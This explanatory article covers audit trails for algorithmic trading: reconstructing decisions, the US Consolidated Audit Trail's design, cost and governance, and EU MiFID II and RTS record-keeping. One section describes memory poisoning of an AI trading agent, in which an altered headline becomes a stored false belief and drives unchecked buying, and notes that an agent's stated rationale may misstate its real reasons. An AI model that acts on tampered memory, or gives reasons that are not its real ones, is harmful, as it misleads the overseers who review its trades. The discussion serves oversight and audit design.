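# Audit trails and after-the-fact reconstruction of algorithmic trading decisions

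## What does it mean to reconstruct a trading decision?

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares and other securities, choosing some or all of the price, size, timing and destination of each order. When a program loses money, breaks a rule or disturbs a market, someone has to establish what it did and who is responsible. They usually start with an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events that a firm or an exchange keeps so that someone other than the decision-maker can check them.

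*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading systems built on large language models, proposes testing whether a reviewer can rebuild a single decision from the records alone. The reviewer should be able to recover the decision's inputs, the background material the system retrieved, the requests it sent to other software, its output and any human intervention. A list of trades alone would not pass. Older trading programs pose the same problem, but in a milder form.

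### The life of an order

Suppose a public pension fund hires an investment adviser, and a portfolio manager there decides to buy 100,000 shares of a fictional company, Northgate Rail, at no more than $20 each. Beason and Wahal (2020), in *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms*, describe what usually happens next. The portfolio manager enters the order into the adviser's order management system, which tracks positions and cash, and the order must pass compliance checks. A trader then picks a broker and one of the broker's algorithms, and can cap the price and the algorithm's share of market volume.

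The order that reaches the broker is the parent order. The algorithm splits it into smaller child orders, because a single order for 100,000 shares would reveal a large buyer and push the price up. Each order has its own order record, which covers origination, routing, changes, cancellation and execution. Part of the Northgate sequence might look like this.

| Time | Event | Who holds a record |
|---|---|---|
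| 10:00:00 | The portfolio manager decides to buy and enters the order | Adviser |
| 10:02:10 | The broker receives the parent order for 100,000 shares | Adviser, broker |
| 10:02:11 | The algorithm sends a child order for 2,000 shares to Exchange A, where it fills at once | Broker, Exchange A |
| 10:02:40 | The algorithm sends a child order for 3,000 shares to Exchange B, where it waits | Broker, Exchange B |
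| 10:05:02 | The algorithm raises the price of the waiting order, and 1,200 shares fill | Broker, Exchange B |
| 10:06:30 | The algorithm cancels the remaining 1,800 shares | Broker, Exchange B |
| 11:40:00 | The last child order fills, and the broker sends the final fill back to the adviser | Adviser, broker, the last exchange |
| 11:45:00 | The adviser divides the shares between the pension fund and its other clients | Adviser |

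Exchange A receives an order for 2,000 shares, with no information about the other 98,000. The adviser's trader may be able to watch the child orders on a screen, but only the broker is sure to have the whole sequence from parent order to final fill. Other traders see only the public trades and the waiting orders that exchanges display.

In the United States, brokers and exchanges report their own steps to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that regulators can search. Its *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025) include an example in which a broker splits a customer's order for 5,000 shares into child orders of 1,500 and 3,500. The broker gives each child order a new identifier and attaches the parent's identifier to it. The firms that receive the child orders report their receipt separately, and the customer reports nothing. According to the Consolidated Audit Trail's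 *FAQs*, an adviser that is a separate company from any broker has no duty to report the orders it originates. The broker reports them, even if the adviser sends them straight to an exchange over the broker's connection. The central record of the Northgate order therefore begins at 10:02:10, after the decision to buy.

Real orders leave much longer records than this one. Beason and Wahal studied 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to one large broker's algorithms between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was worth $287,000, about a seventh of the Northgate order, and lasted 84 minutes. It produced 126 child orders, 38 of which led to a fill. An investigator who looked only at completed trades would miss most of what these algorithms did.

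### Fixed rules and trained models

The broker's algorithm in this example follows fixed rules written by a programmer, such as "if the order has waited two minutes and the market price has risen, raise the bid by three cents" and "if our purchases reach 5 percent of recent volume, cancel what is waiting". With the code, the trader's settings and the market data for 10:06:30, a competent reader can work out why the algorithm cancelled those 1,800 shares.

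An AI manager is an AI system that decides what a fund buys and sells, within a mandate that people set. It would take over the portfolio manager's job, while the same fixed-rule algorithm could still split the orders. The AI manager's decision would then fall in the first row of the table, where only the adviser keeps a record.

If the AI manager runs on a large language model, its behaviour depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. There may be billions of them, and nobody can point to the one that holds a rule about railway shares. Its behaviour also depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, from standing instructions to the morning's news. Many systems add a memory, made up of notes that the software saves in one session and feeds back in later ones. The model may make tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to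 look up a price or enter an order. A change to any of these can change what the fund buys. The model is usually stochastic too, meaning it can give different outputs for identical inputs.

The two kinds of program overlap somewhat. Ren and colleagues describe AI systems that write their trading signals as formulas, which a reviewer can inspect and test much like a rule written by a person. The hard cases are models that read the news and pick the trade themselves.

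### Four questions about one decision

Event reconstruction means establishing from records what happened, in what order and by whose action. Order records from the broker and the exchange can settle this, provided that their clocks agree and their identifiers match. It needs no access to the program, and its great strength is that two firms hold separate records of most steps. *FIDES-Live* (2026), a method for auditing AI trading agents, illustrates its limits. The method compares an agent's decisions, commitments, order receipts, account state and reports with one another. This can expose a report that does not match the account, but even when everything matches, it does not establish the reasoning behind the trades.

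*Which person or program decided?* In the Northgate case, the portfolio manager chose the stock and the amount, the trader chose the algorithm and its limits, and the algorithm chose each price and exchange. The cancellation at 10:06:30 could have come from the algorithm's rule, the trader's 5 percent cap or a person pressing a button. To tell these apart, an investigator needs records of approvals, log-ins, settings and which version of which program was running, little of which an exchange will hold.

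To test whether the program would decide the same way again, the investigator needs the program itself. Replay means running it again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record. Even a fixed-rule algorithm needs more than its code for this, because it reacts to its own fills. Beason and Wahal found that how aggressively these algorithms priced their next orders depended on which of the previous ones had traded. The investigator can't rerun the original market, so the replay has to feed the algorithm a saved copy of what the market sent back.

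The stated conditions matter more when the manager is an AI. Raffi Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes rerunning an agent on frozen tool responses from rerunning it on live tools whose data have since changed. If the AI manager looked up Northgate Rail at $19.95, a rerun that finds the price at $23 tests what it would do today. The paper also distinguishes repeating a decision from repeating the steps that led to it. Two runs may both end in a purchase even though only one checked the company's accounts, and a reviewer who compares only the final answers will miss that difference. A run may also make the same lookups and then decline to buy, which a reviewer will miss by comparing only the names of the tools.

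Part of reconstructing a trading decision is explaining why the system made it. For a fixed-rule algorithm, the code and inputs together are the explanation. For an AI manager, the closest available substitute is the reason the model wrote down, and the best that record-keeping can do is save that reason at the time. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a deployed agent that trades in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on future events. The agent's software stored the markets it scanned, the candidates it dropped, its probability estimates and its stated rationale, so that later review would not depend on explanations written afterwards. The stored rationale may not be the real cause of the trade, and Ren and colleagues advise treating it as a claim to test.

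A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If an AI manager buys Northgate Rail in all of a hundred replays, it is consistent, but the investigator may still not know why it bought the stock. Replays can help explain the purchase when the investigator changes one input at a time. If the manager no longer buys the stock after a particular headline is removed, that headline influenced the decision.

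### Three assumptions behind the existing rules

Regulators already require firms to test trading algorithms, validate models and keep order records. Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions behind these requirements and argue that none of them holds for AI trading agents.

Existing regimes assume that the logic behind a decision is written down and open to inspection. An AI manager supplies a free-text reason instead of a rule, and that reason may misstate why it acted or which inputs counted. Order records never contained the reason for a trade. Investigators could get it from the code or from the person who placed the order, and an AI manager weakens the second source. Ren and colleagues conclude that the order trail still shows what an agent ordered "but no longer why", which slightly overstates what the trail showed before.

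Existing regimes also take the system's state to be the firm's book, the list of what it owns and owes, which the firm reconciles with its broker's records every day. An AI manager also has state in its memory. Ren and colleagues give an invented case in which a trading agent receives an altered headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA. The agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive, buys 2,000 shares two days later and orders 1,000 more two days after that. The broker fills only 800 of the second order, so the agent's count is 3,000 shares and the broker's is 2,800. Daily reconciliation would catch the missing 200 shares but not the false belief, because the broker's records don't cover the agent's memory. To find the false belief, a reviewer would have to trace the stored note back to the headline and discover that the original news feed never carried it. In experiments that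 the survey reviews, tampering with agents' stored records led to extreme concentration and large losses without triggering the risk controls, and corrupted memories persisted from one session to the next.

The remaining assumption is that a validated version will do the same thing on the same inputs until the firm replaces it through a controlled change. Stochastic output undermines this assumption because the same inputs can produce different outputs, to a degree that varies widely between models. The assumption also fails when a fund rents its model from a vendor, since the vendor may update the model without notice and the fund may never have held the weights. A reviewer who reruns a decision and gets a different answer therefore cannot tell whether the cause was chance, a new version or a changed input, unless the decision record (everything the firm retained about that decision) identifies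 the version and the inputs.

None of the three was ever perfectly true. Firms lose track of code versions, and fixed-rule programs have bugs their documentation doesn't mention. But in those cases the firm has failed to meet a standard it could have met. With an AI manager, a firm could follow every existing procedure and still be unable to show why it bought Northgate Rail.

### Who asks, and what they must prove

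An internal auditor works for the firm and has to show its board whether the controls worked. The people who build and run a model are usually called the first line of defence, independent validators the second and internal audit the third. The auditor may pick decisions that went well, and mainly wants to know who authorised them and which version of the model was running. After a loss, the reviewer instead traces the loss back to its cause, then looks for every other decision that the cause affected.

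A public audit office, which typically reports to a legislature, may also examine the pension fund. It has to establish whether the fund kept to the law and its mandate, whether its accounts are right and, in many countries, whether the public got value for money. The manager's reasons for buying a stock bear directly on value for money. But the Consolidated Audit Trail is open to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and to the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, so an audit office would presumably have to ask the fund, the adviser and the broker for their records.

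In court, the side that brings a claim must prove each element of it, on the balance of probabilities in most civil cases and beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones. Accusations of fraud or market manipulation often depend on intent. A sequence of placed and cancelled orders may suggest intent, but proving it tends to require evidence about the people who designed, configured or supervised the program and what they knew.

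US law requires an exchange to enforce its members' compliance with securities law and with the exchange's own rules. To do this, it must show that a given member's orders broke one of them, and its own order records often provide most of the evidence. The SEC's job is broader because it must follow conduct across exchanges and firms for surveillance, enforcement cases and reconstructions of market-wide events. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the Consolidated Audit Trail is the only source that currently gives regulators order-level information across markets.

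## What does the US Consolidated Audit Trail record?

The Consolidated Audit Trail records almost every step that an order for a US share or share option takes after a broker receives it, but not the reason for the order or a code for the algorithm that handled it. The system took fourteen years to build and has cost several times what the SEC expected. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking it over.

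### From blue sheets to one database

For decades the SEC found out who was behind a trade by sending brokers questionnaires, called blue sheets after the colour of the paper, on which the brokers listed their customers' trades. When trading volume jumped in the late 1980s, the SEC agreed on a common electronic format with the self-regulatory organisations, meaning the exchanges and the brokers' own supervisory body, now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Regulators still use electronic blue sheets, but the sheets cover completed trades and not orders, and a regulator has to request each batch.

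The first large record of orders, the Order Audit Trail System, came out of a legal settlement. A 1996 SEC order required FINRA's predecessor to build it as a time-sequenced record of orders and trades in Nasdaq shares. A similar order in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build one for options. FINRA's system eventually covered all exchange-listed shares, and FINRA added data from the exchanges it supervised under contract. According to the SEC, combining these sources into a single trail was still slow and prone to error. Some sets of records had no key fields in common, so analysts could not join them.

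The SEC proposed requiring one audit trail system for the whole market on 26 May 2010, according to its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. Twenty days earlier, US share prices had plunged and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". The SEC adopted Rule 613 in 2012, leaving the design to the exchanges and FINRA, and approved their plan in November 2016. Brokers joined in phases from 2020, and FINRA shut down its older system in September 2021. On 15 July 2024, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the new system was fully in place.

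### What firms report, and when

A broker files a report when it receives an order from a customer or creates one of its own. It files another when it sends the order to another broker or an exchange, which reports receiving it. Further reports cover changes, cancellations and executions. If a broker passes an order between its own departments, Rule 613 also requires it to report which desk received the order. After the trade, a broker that allocates the shares to particular client accounts reports the allocation.

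Each report identifies the firm and the order and gives the date, the time and any terms that apply to the event. The National Law Review's summary of FINRA's proposed rules, written before brokers began reporting, lists the security's symbol, the price, the size, the order type and any special handling instructions among those terms. Brokers may hire another company to file the reports for them.

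Reports are due by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day. The system's operator, FINRA CAT, a FINRA subsidiary, checks them and returns the faulty ones. The 2016 plan gave firms until the third trading day after the event to make corrections, and promised regulators corrected data on the fifth. On that timetable, a regulator looking into a Monday trade would have a first version on Tuesday and a corrected one the following Monday. Because reports arrive the next morning, the system can't let the SEC watch the whole market in real time, although Benjamin Schiffrin of the advocacy group Better Markets, cited in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026), credits it with doing so.

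The plan also requires brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and exchanges within 100 microseconds. The tolerance is one second for events handled manually, such as a telephone order. Timestamps go down to the millisecond, or further if the firm's systems are more precise.

Timestamps from a clock that meets this standard can still put events in the wrong order. Suppose the Northgate broker's clock runs 40 milliseconds fast and a child order takes one millisecond to reach Exchange B. The timestamps will then show the order arriving 39 milliseconds before it left. This does little harm for a single order, because the identifiers in the reports show which event came first. But if two brokers each receive an order for the same stock within a tenth of a second of each other, the records may not show which customer was first.

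### How separate reports become one order

Each firm assigns its own number to an order, so FINRA CAT links the reports afterwards by matching the identifiers that neighbouring reports share. Here is the Northgate child order that went to Exchange B, simplified and without the price change at 10:05:02.

| Report | Filed by | Event | Firm's own order number | Link to another record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
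| 1 | Broker | Receives the parent order for 100,000 shares | P1 | Account code F9 |
| 2 | Broker | Creates a child order for 3,000 shares | C2 | Parent P1 |
| 3 | Broker | Sends the child order to Exchange B | C2 | Route R2 |
| 4 | Exchange B | Accepts an order for 3,000 shares | B52 | Route R2 |
| 5 | Exchange B | Fills 1,200 shares | B52 | None needed |
| 6 | Exchange B | Cancels 1,800 shares | B52 | None needed |

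P1 links report 1 to report 2, and C2 links report 2 to report 3. R2 links the broker's reports to the exchange's, and B52 links the remaining reports at the exchange. FINRA CAT can then give all six reports the same identifier, so a regulator can follow them from account F9 to the 1,200 shares.

Suppose the broker's software leaves R2 out of report 3. The chain breaks into two pieces. The first shows an order leaving the broker but not arriving anywhere. The second shows an order at Exchange B buying 1,200 shares, with no link to a customer. Every fact about the trade is still in the database, but a search on account F9 returns the parent order without the purchase. A search that starts from the purchase gets only as far as the broker, because Exchange B knows which member sent the order but not which customer it was for. An analyst could try to match the pieces by stock, size and time,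 but would be guessing if the broker had sent Exchange B four orders for 3,000 Northgate shares in the same second for four different customers.

The operator's checks should catch this error, since report 3 has no match, and the broker would have to correct it. A wrong identifier could be worse than a missing one. If the broker entered R3 by mistake and R3 belonged to another customer's order of the same size, the purchase might be linked to the wrong customer and look normal.

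Such errors can occur in many places. If each of the 126 child orders in Beason and Wahal's average parent order produced only the equivalents of reports 2, 3 and 4, the parent would generate 379 reports, not counting fills, price changes or cancellations. Brokers also sometimes combine several customers' orders into one larger order, so a single execution has to be traced back to several customers.

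### From accounts to customers

The broker assigns the account code F9, which has no meaning at any other firm. A separate file links it to a customer code that is the same at every broker. For an individual, the broker runs the person's taxpayer number through a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and submits only the fingerprint. A walled-off part of the central system then transforms the fingerprint again to produce the customer code. A person's code is the same everywhere because every broker starts with the same taxpayer number and uses the same hash function.

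The customer code matters most when someone spreads activity across firms. A trader might enter orders to buy 50,000 Northgate shares through one broker, sell 4,000 shares through a second broker as the price rises, and cancel the buy orders five seconds later. The first broker would have a record of some cancelled orders, and the second would have an ordinary sale. Only someone who can connect the two accounts has grounds to suspect that the buy orders were a bluff. The regulator can connect them through the customer code without knowing the trader's name, then ask either broker who the customer is.

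Rule 613 defines the customer as the account holder and anyone else authorised to give the broker instructions for the account. For the pension fund's account, that would include the adviser. Software is not a customer, so if the adviser handed its decisions to an AI manager, the customer code would still lead to the adviser.

Big traders have an additional identifier. Under a 2011 SEC rule, anyone who exercises investment discretion over trades of at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader. The SEC issues a number, which the trader gives to its brokers. The brokers keep it with their trade records and supply it on request through the blue sheet system, along with the time of each trade. The Northgate order, at about $2 million, would not trigger the rule alone, but an adviser that manages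 money for a pension fund may well reach the threshold through its other trades. The number then covers everything the adviser trades, so it doesn't distinguish one of the adviser's programs from another.

### What the records leave out

Rule 613 does not require an algorithm identifier, a code that names the algorithm responsible for a decision or an execution, though European rules do. The nearest US substitutes are the handling instructions, which describe how the customer wants the order worked, and the desk code, which may show that the order went to an electronic trading desk. A regulator could not use either to determine which of a broker's algorithms handled the Northgate order, or which version. If a trading firm ran each strategy in a separate account, the account codes would distinguish the strategies, but the regulator would need the firm's help to learn which strategy was in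 which account.

The database also has no field for the reason behind an order, although a regulator can infer some things from the pattern of orders, as with the trader who bluffed with buy orders and then sold. Its records would not be enough to determine what caused the Northgate cancellation.

An order's behaviour can depend partly on settings outside the order. For example, a broker can put a standing instruction on its connection to an exchange to cancel any order that would trade against another of the broker's own, and this applies to everything sent over that connection. The SEC lists earlier changes to the reporting requirements in four areas: these port-level settings, spoken dealings on exchange floors, electronic requests for quotes that nobody can act on immediately, and the links between customers' orders and the combined order that a broker executes for them.

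The system covers exchange-listed shares, listed options and shares that trade off-exchange. It does not cover futures, which have a different regulator, or bonds and currencies. If a program sells stock-index futures in Chicago and buys the underlying shares in New York, the database records only the share purchases, which can look like a plain bet on rising prices. The system would also miss much of the trading of a large public fund, which typically holds bonds and may use futures to adjust its exposure.

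The audit trail also no longer records names. In March 2020, the SEC exempted the exchanges from collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. A second exemption, in February 2025, covered the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the United States. An order of January 2026 made both exemptions permanent. It also allowed the exchanges to drop the names of companies, foreign individuals and authorised traders, and to delete the names and addresses they had already collected.

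### Volume and cost

The forecast in the 2016 plan was more than 58 billion records per trading day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. The system took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total was more than ten times the forecast. Options account for a lot of the growth in market activity. A single share can have hundreds of options with different prices and expiry dates, and market makers revise their quotes on many of them whenever the share price moves. SEC staff put the median number of options quotes per day at 8.8 billion in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

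The SEC estimated in 2016 that running the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA originally approved a budget of over $248 million for 2025. Their 2026 budget is about $156 million, nearly three times the SEC's estimate.

The original estimates imply a cost of about $3.80 per million records, whereas the 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60. So the operator spends less per record than planned, and the overrun comes from the number of records. Critics can fairly respond that the volume is expensive only because of choices about how much data to collect, how quickly to link it and how long to keep it.

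Recent savings have come from those choices. In December 2025 the exchanges and FINRA filed an amendment with the SEC to reduce costs further, together with draft wording for a "Reduced Linkage Processing Timeline". On 27 March 2026 the SEC approved a set of cost-saving amendments, which include deleting data more than three years old. The 2016 plan had called for keeping data for at least six years. The SEC generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so an investigation that starts in the fourth year after a trade may have to do without the central record and rely on the firms' own records. This is a real loss for investigating misconduct that comes to light slowly, such as a flaw in a program that loses a little money every day.

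### Who should pay, and who should be in charge

Brokers have objected for years to paying for a system they don't control. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding arrangement that split the fee on each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, and let the exchanges pass their third on to brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged it. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the SEC's approval order because the agency had not justified letting the exchanges pass on all their costs and had relied on a 2016 economic analysis that no longer matched the real expense.

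The SEC approved a revised arrangement on 16 March 2026, and the association returned to the same court eight days later. Meanwhile, the SEC (2026) published a notice in May setting out a fee on the brokers that execute trades, to cover costs from May to December.

The association also objects on privacy grounds. Its president, Chris Iacovella, calls the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposes Americans to warrantless government surveillance and to hacking by foreign states (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). A lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data led to more calls for removing the codes that identify individual investors. In a separate Texas case, the plaintiffs dispute the SEC's authority to order the system at all. In February 2026 the court agreed to keep the case on hold until mid-July.

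The argument that the database is a honeypot for thieves is much weaker now that the names are gone. Someone who stole it today would get trading histories listed under codes. A thief could still recognise some investors by their trades, and professional firms worry about exposing their strategies as well as their names. Removing the names also slows investigators, because regulators still rely on blue sheets to learn who a customer is. Brokers therefore still send personal data to the government, but in batches. In its April 2026 review, the SEC also asks about the security of the blue sheet system.

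By contrast, FINRA (2026) told the SEC in June that a consolidated trail is essential to market oversight. It supported the March cuts, and further cuts that don't make the system less useful to regulators. FINRA has an interest because its subsidiary runs the system, but the history before 2012 supports its view, since regulators tried for years to assemble the same information from separate sources and did it badly.

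The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the brokers' main trade group, has focused on who controls the CAT. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, it blames the present structure for insular decisions and large cost overruns, and asks the SEC to pay for the system out of its own budget. SIFMA's members would save money if the SEC did, but the complaint about incentives is reasonable because the exchanges and FINRA have set budgets that brokers largely pay.

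### The proposal of November 2026

By August the SEC's chairman supported the idea. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, told the system's operating committee that investors and market participants wanted the SEC to take more responsibility for managing and funding it. He asked his staff to draft a rule that would give the agency that responsibility, using the existing infrastructure and reporting specifications, and expected the transition to last until late 2027.

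The SEC's proposal, issued on 20 November 2026, would rescind Rule 613, which requires the exchanges and FINRA to run the system jointly. A new rule, 17a-26, would require exchanges, FINRA and brokers to report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or to a company it appoints. This would not make it easier for a regulator to tell which program had sent an order.

The SEC's proposal would move the clock standards into federal rules and keep the current limits for brokers. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep logs of the checks for at least three years. If two firms' timestamps conflicted in a reconstruction, an investigator could use the logs to look up how far off each clock was.

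Randall reports that the plan is meant to cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. That is almost two-thirds of the 2026 budget of about $156 million, so the figure probably includes savings that the SEC has already made.

Most of the organisations that fought over the old arrangement like the new one. The American Securities Association welcomed it, and so did SIFMA, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Nasdaq, Cboe and FINRA had already told the SEC in response to the April review that they favoured funding through Congress. Nasdaq and Cboe also want all exchanges to be guaranteed equal access to the data, a sensible request since they are about to give up control of a system they use to police their own members.

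Funding is the main remaining concern. Congress would appropriate the money each year, and the SEC would offset it with user fees so that taxpayers would not bear the cost. NJTODAY.NEWS reports that Better Markets supports SEC control but wants a reliable source of funding in place first. It points to the SEC's acknowledgement that uncertain appropriations could disrupt the system, and that the audit trail might have to compete with the agency's other programmes when its budget is tight. Better Markets also wants the SEC to keep the current reporting requirements, after sharp reductions in recent years. The SEC has said it is still considering other changes to what firms report but will deal with governance and funding first. Comments on the proposal are due by 25 January 2027.

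## What must algorithmic traders in Europe record?

In Europe, a firm that trades for itself or manages a client's money has to tell its regulator which person or algorithm decided on each trade, and which one executed it. US rules require neither. But Europe has no equivalent of the US Consolidated Audit Trail. European regulators routinely receive reports of completed trades, and have to ask exchanges and firms for most other information about an order.

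### How the rules fit together

Two EU laws passed in 2014 contain the main duties. Article 17 of MiFID II, the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, requires firms engaged in algorithmic trading to test and control their systems, and high-frequency traders to keep detailed records of their orders. Article 25 of its companion regulation, MiFIR, requires investment firms to keep the relevant data on all their orders and transactions for five years. Exchanges and other trading venues must keep data on the orders in their systems for at least five years. Article 26 requires firms to report each completed transaction to their national regulator by the end of the next working day.

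Technical standards fill in the details. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, drafts them, and the European Commission adopts them. They also have short working names. For example, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is called RTS 6, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) is called RTS 22.

| Standard | Subject | Who holds the data | Developments in 2025 and 2026 |
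|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 6 | Testing and control of algorithms, and high-frequency traders' order records | The firm | ESMA issued non-binding guidance in February 2026 |
| RTS 22 | Reports of completed transactions | The national regulator | ESMA dropped planned changes in June 2025 and proposed a wider reform in July 2026 |
| RTS 24 | Venues' order records | The venue | ESMA dropped planned changes in June 2025 |
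| RTS 25 | Accuracy of clocks | Not applicable | New rules replaced it on 2 March 2026 |

ESMA consulted on amending RTS 22 and RTS 24. In its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025), it decided against this because much of the burden on firms came from separate reporting regimes for securities, derivatives and securities financing. Its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommended a single framework in which firms would report each transaction once. The reform concerns transactions, so it would not create a central record of orders.

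ESMA also plans to ease some reporting requirements sooner. It lists optional fields that national regulators would stop treating as a priority, but the list doesn't include the fields that name algorithms. Firms that find mistakes in old reports would normally have to correct the last three years instead of the last five, although a regulator could still ask for five in serious cases. If a firm discovered that it had reported the wrong algorithm for four years, the oldest reports might stay wrong. The firm should still have its own records from that time, because it would still have to keep them for five years.

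### A transaction report, filled in

RTS 6 distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which generate and submit the orders. In a transaction report, field 57 identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one that chose the venue or any other condition of the execution.

Suppose the Northgate order took place in Europe, one investment firm both managed the pension fund's money and traded on the exchanges, and an AI manager at the firm chose the stock. The firm's report on the 1,200 shares it bought at Exchange B might include these entries.

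| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Executing firm | The firm's 20-character legal entity identifier |
| Buyer | The pension fund's legal entity identifier |
| Instrument | Northgate Rail's 12-character securities code |
| Date and time | 14 September 2026, 10:05:02.417 |
| Quantity and price | 1,200 shares at €19.98 |
| Venue | Exchange B's market code |
| 57: Investment decision within firm | PENSEL04 (the AI manager) |
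| 59: Execution within firm | SLICE11 (the fixed-rule algorithm that splits orders) |

If a human portfolio manager had chosen the stock, field 57 would contain that person's two-letter nationality code and a national identifier, under *Article 6 Designation to identify natural persons*. (This appears in the handbook of the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, which reproduces RTS 22.) The firm fills in field 57 only if it makes the decision for itself or under a client's discretionary mandate. If the pension fund ran the AI manager on its own computers and sent the firm finished orders, the field would be empty, and the report would name the fund but not its software.

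The firm makes up the code that identifies the algorithm, subject to three conditions in the FCA's *Article 8 Identification of person or computer algorithm*. The code must be unique to each set of program code or trading strategy, whatever instruments and markets the algorithm trades. The firm must use it consistently for that algorithm or version, and can't later reuse it for anything else.

These conditions make the label useful for searching. A regulator suspicious of the Northgate purchase can find every other trade that PENSEL04 decided on, in any share on any market. If the suspicious pattern also appears in trades that people decided on but SLICE11 executed, the execution algorithm is the more likely source. This is roughly the purpose of field 59. RTS 22 explains that whoever sets the conditions of an execution may thereby be responsible for market abuse.

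Each field has room for only one name, so when several people or algorithms contribute to an execution, the firm names the one primarily responsible. The trader who capped the algorithm's share of the market at 5 percent would not appear in the report, even if the cap caused the trouble. The codes also have no meaning outside the firm. If two firms rented the same AI model from one vendor and both bought Northgate Rail, they would report different codes, and the regulator could not tell from the reports that both had used the same model.

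Article 8 also leaves unclear whether a new version needs a new code. It mentions versions, but it lets a firm attach the code to a trading strategy. A firm that retrained its AI manager every month could argue that the strategy was unchanged and keep reporting PENSEL04, though someone else could argue that new weights make a new set of code. The wording supports either reading, so a constant label in the reports is weak evidence that the same version was running throughout.

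### Testing, approval and the record of changes

RTS 6 applies to firms that engage in algorithmic trading. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains that trading is algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, for a purpose other than simple routing. This is true even if a person approves every order. The rules therefore cover an AI manager that drafts an order for 100,000 Northgate shares and waits for a trader's approval. They don't cover a program that only alerts the trader to an opportunity, provided that no algorithm then executes the order.

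The firm must set out how it will develop and test an algorithm before launching or substantially updating it. The tests should establish that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the venue's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must do most of this testing away from the live system. A person designated by senior management authorises the launch, and the firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the positions.

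Most of these testing rules in RTS 6 do not apply to algorithms that only make investment decisions, if people execute the orders by hand. The AI manager in the example does not qualify for this exemption because SLICE11 executes its orders. A fund could avoid the testing by having a human trader execute the orders, although the model's choice of stock might be just as bad.

The most useful part of RTS 6 for later investigators is a short rule on software changes. The firm must keep records showing who made each material change and when, who approved it and what kind of change it was. A person designated by senior management must review the change before it reaches the live system.

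The firm's log might have an entry for 11 September, three days before the Northgate purchase: "PENSEL04 retrained on data to 31 August; made by A. Lind; approved by R. Moreau". From this, an investigator can infer that the retrained version bought the shares, even though the transaction reports carry the same code before and after the change. The inference fails if the firm was running both versions at once, or if it made another change on 12 September that it did not consider material. The entry only describes the change, and RTS 6 does not expressly require the firm to keep the software itself, so an investigator may know which version bought the shares and still be unable to run it.

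A firm could hardly comply with RTS 6 without an inventory of its algorithms, although no article requires one. It has to review and validate all its trading algorithms and strategies every year, and consider how many run in parallel and what inputs they rely on. The risk management function writes the validation report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. The firm also has to test each year whether its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months.

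The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent to a venue. It needs this because it must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at once in an emergency, and it can't cancel only one algorithm's orders unless it knows which ones they are. Investigators can also use this information, which covers orders that never traded as well as those that did.

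RTS 6 requires a firm's surveillance system to be able to "replay" order and transaction data after the event, so that staff can look for market manipulation. This requirement covers only the orders and trades, not rerunning the algorithm.

### When an algorithm counts as changed

The duties to retest and to log changes depend on whether a change is "material" or an update "substantial", and RTS 6 defines neither word. ESMA's briefing, published on 26 February 2026, treats the two as one idea. It covers any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile or compliance of an algorithm, a trading system or a strategy. ESMA gives these examples:

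- new rules for determining price, timing or quantity
- different order types, or a different way of splitting or routing orders
- use in new instruments, venues or asset classes
- new risk thresholds, alerts or emergency shut-off logic
- a new outside supplier or data feed
- retraining or modifying a machine-learning component

The word "may" makes the definition wide. A rewritten prompt is not on the list, but it fits the definition because it could alter what an AI manager buys. A firm that retrained its model every night would have to approve and record a change every day. Many firms would find that excessive, and they could point out that the briefing is not binding and describes retesting after the listed changes as good practice to consider. But the underlying duty to record material changes is binding, and a firm that left retraining out of its log would now be contradicting ESMA's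 published view of what "material change" means.

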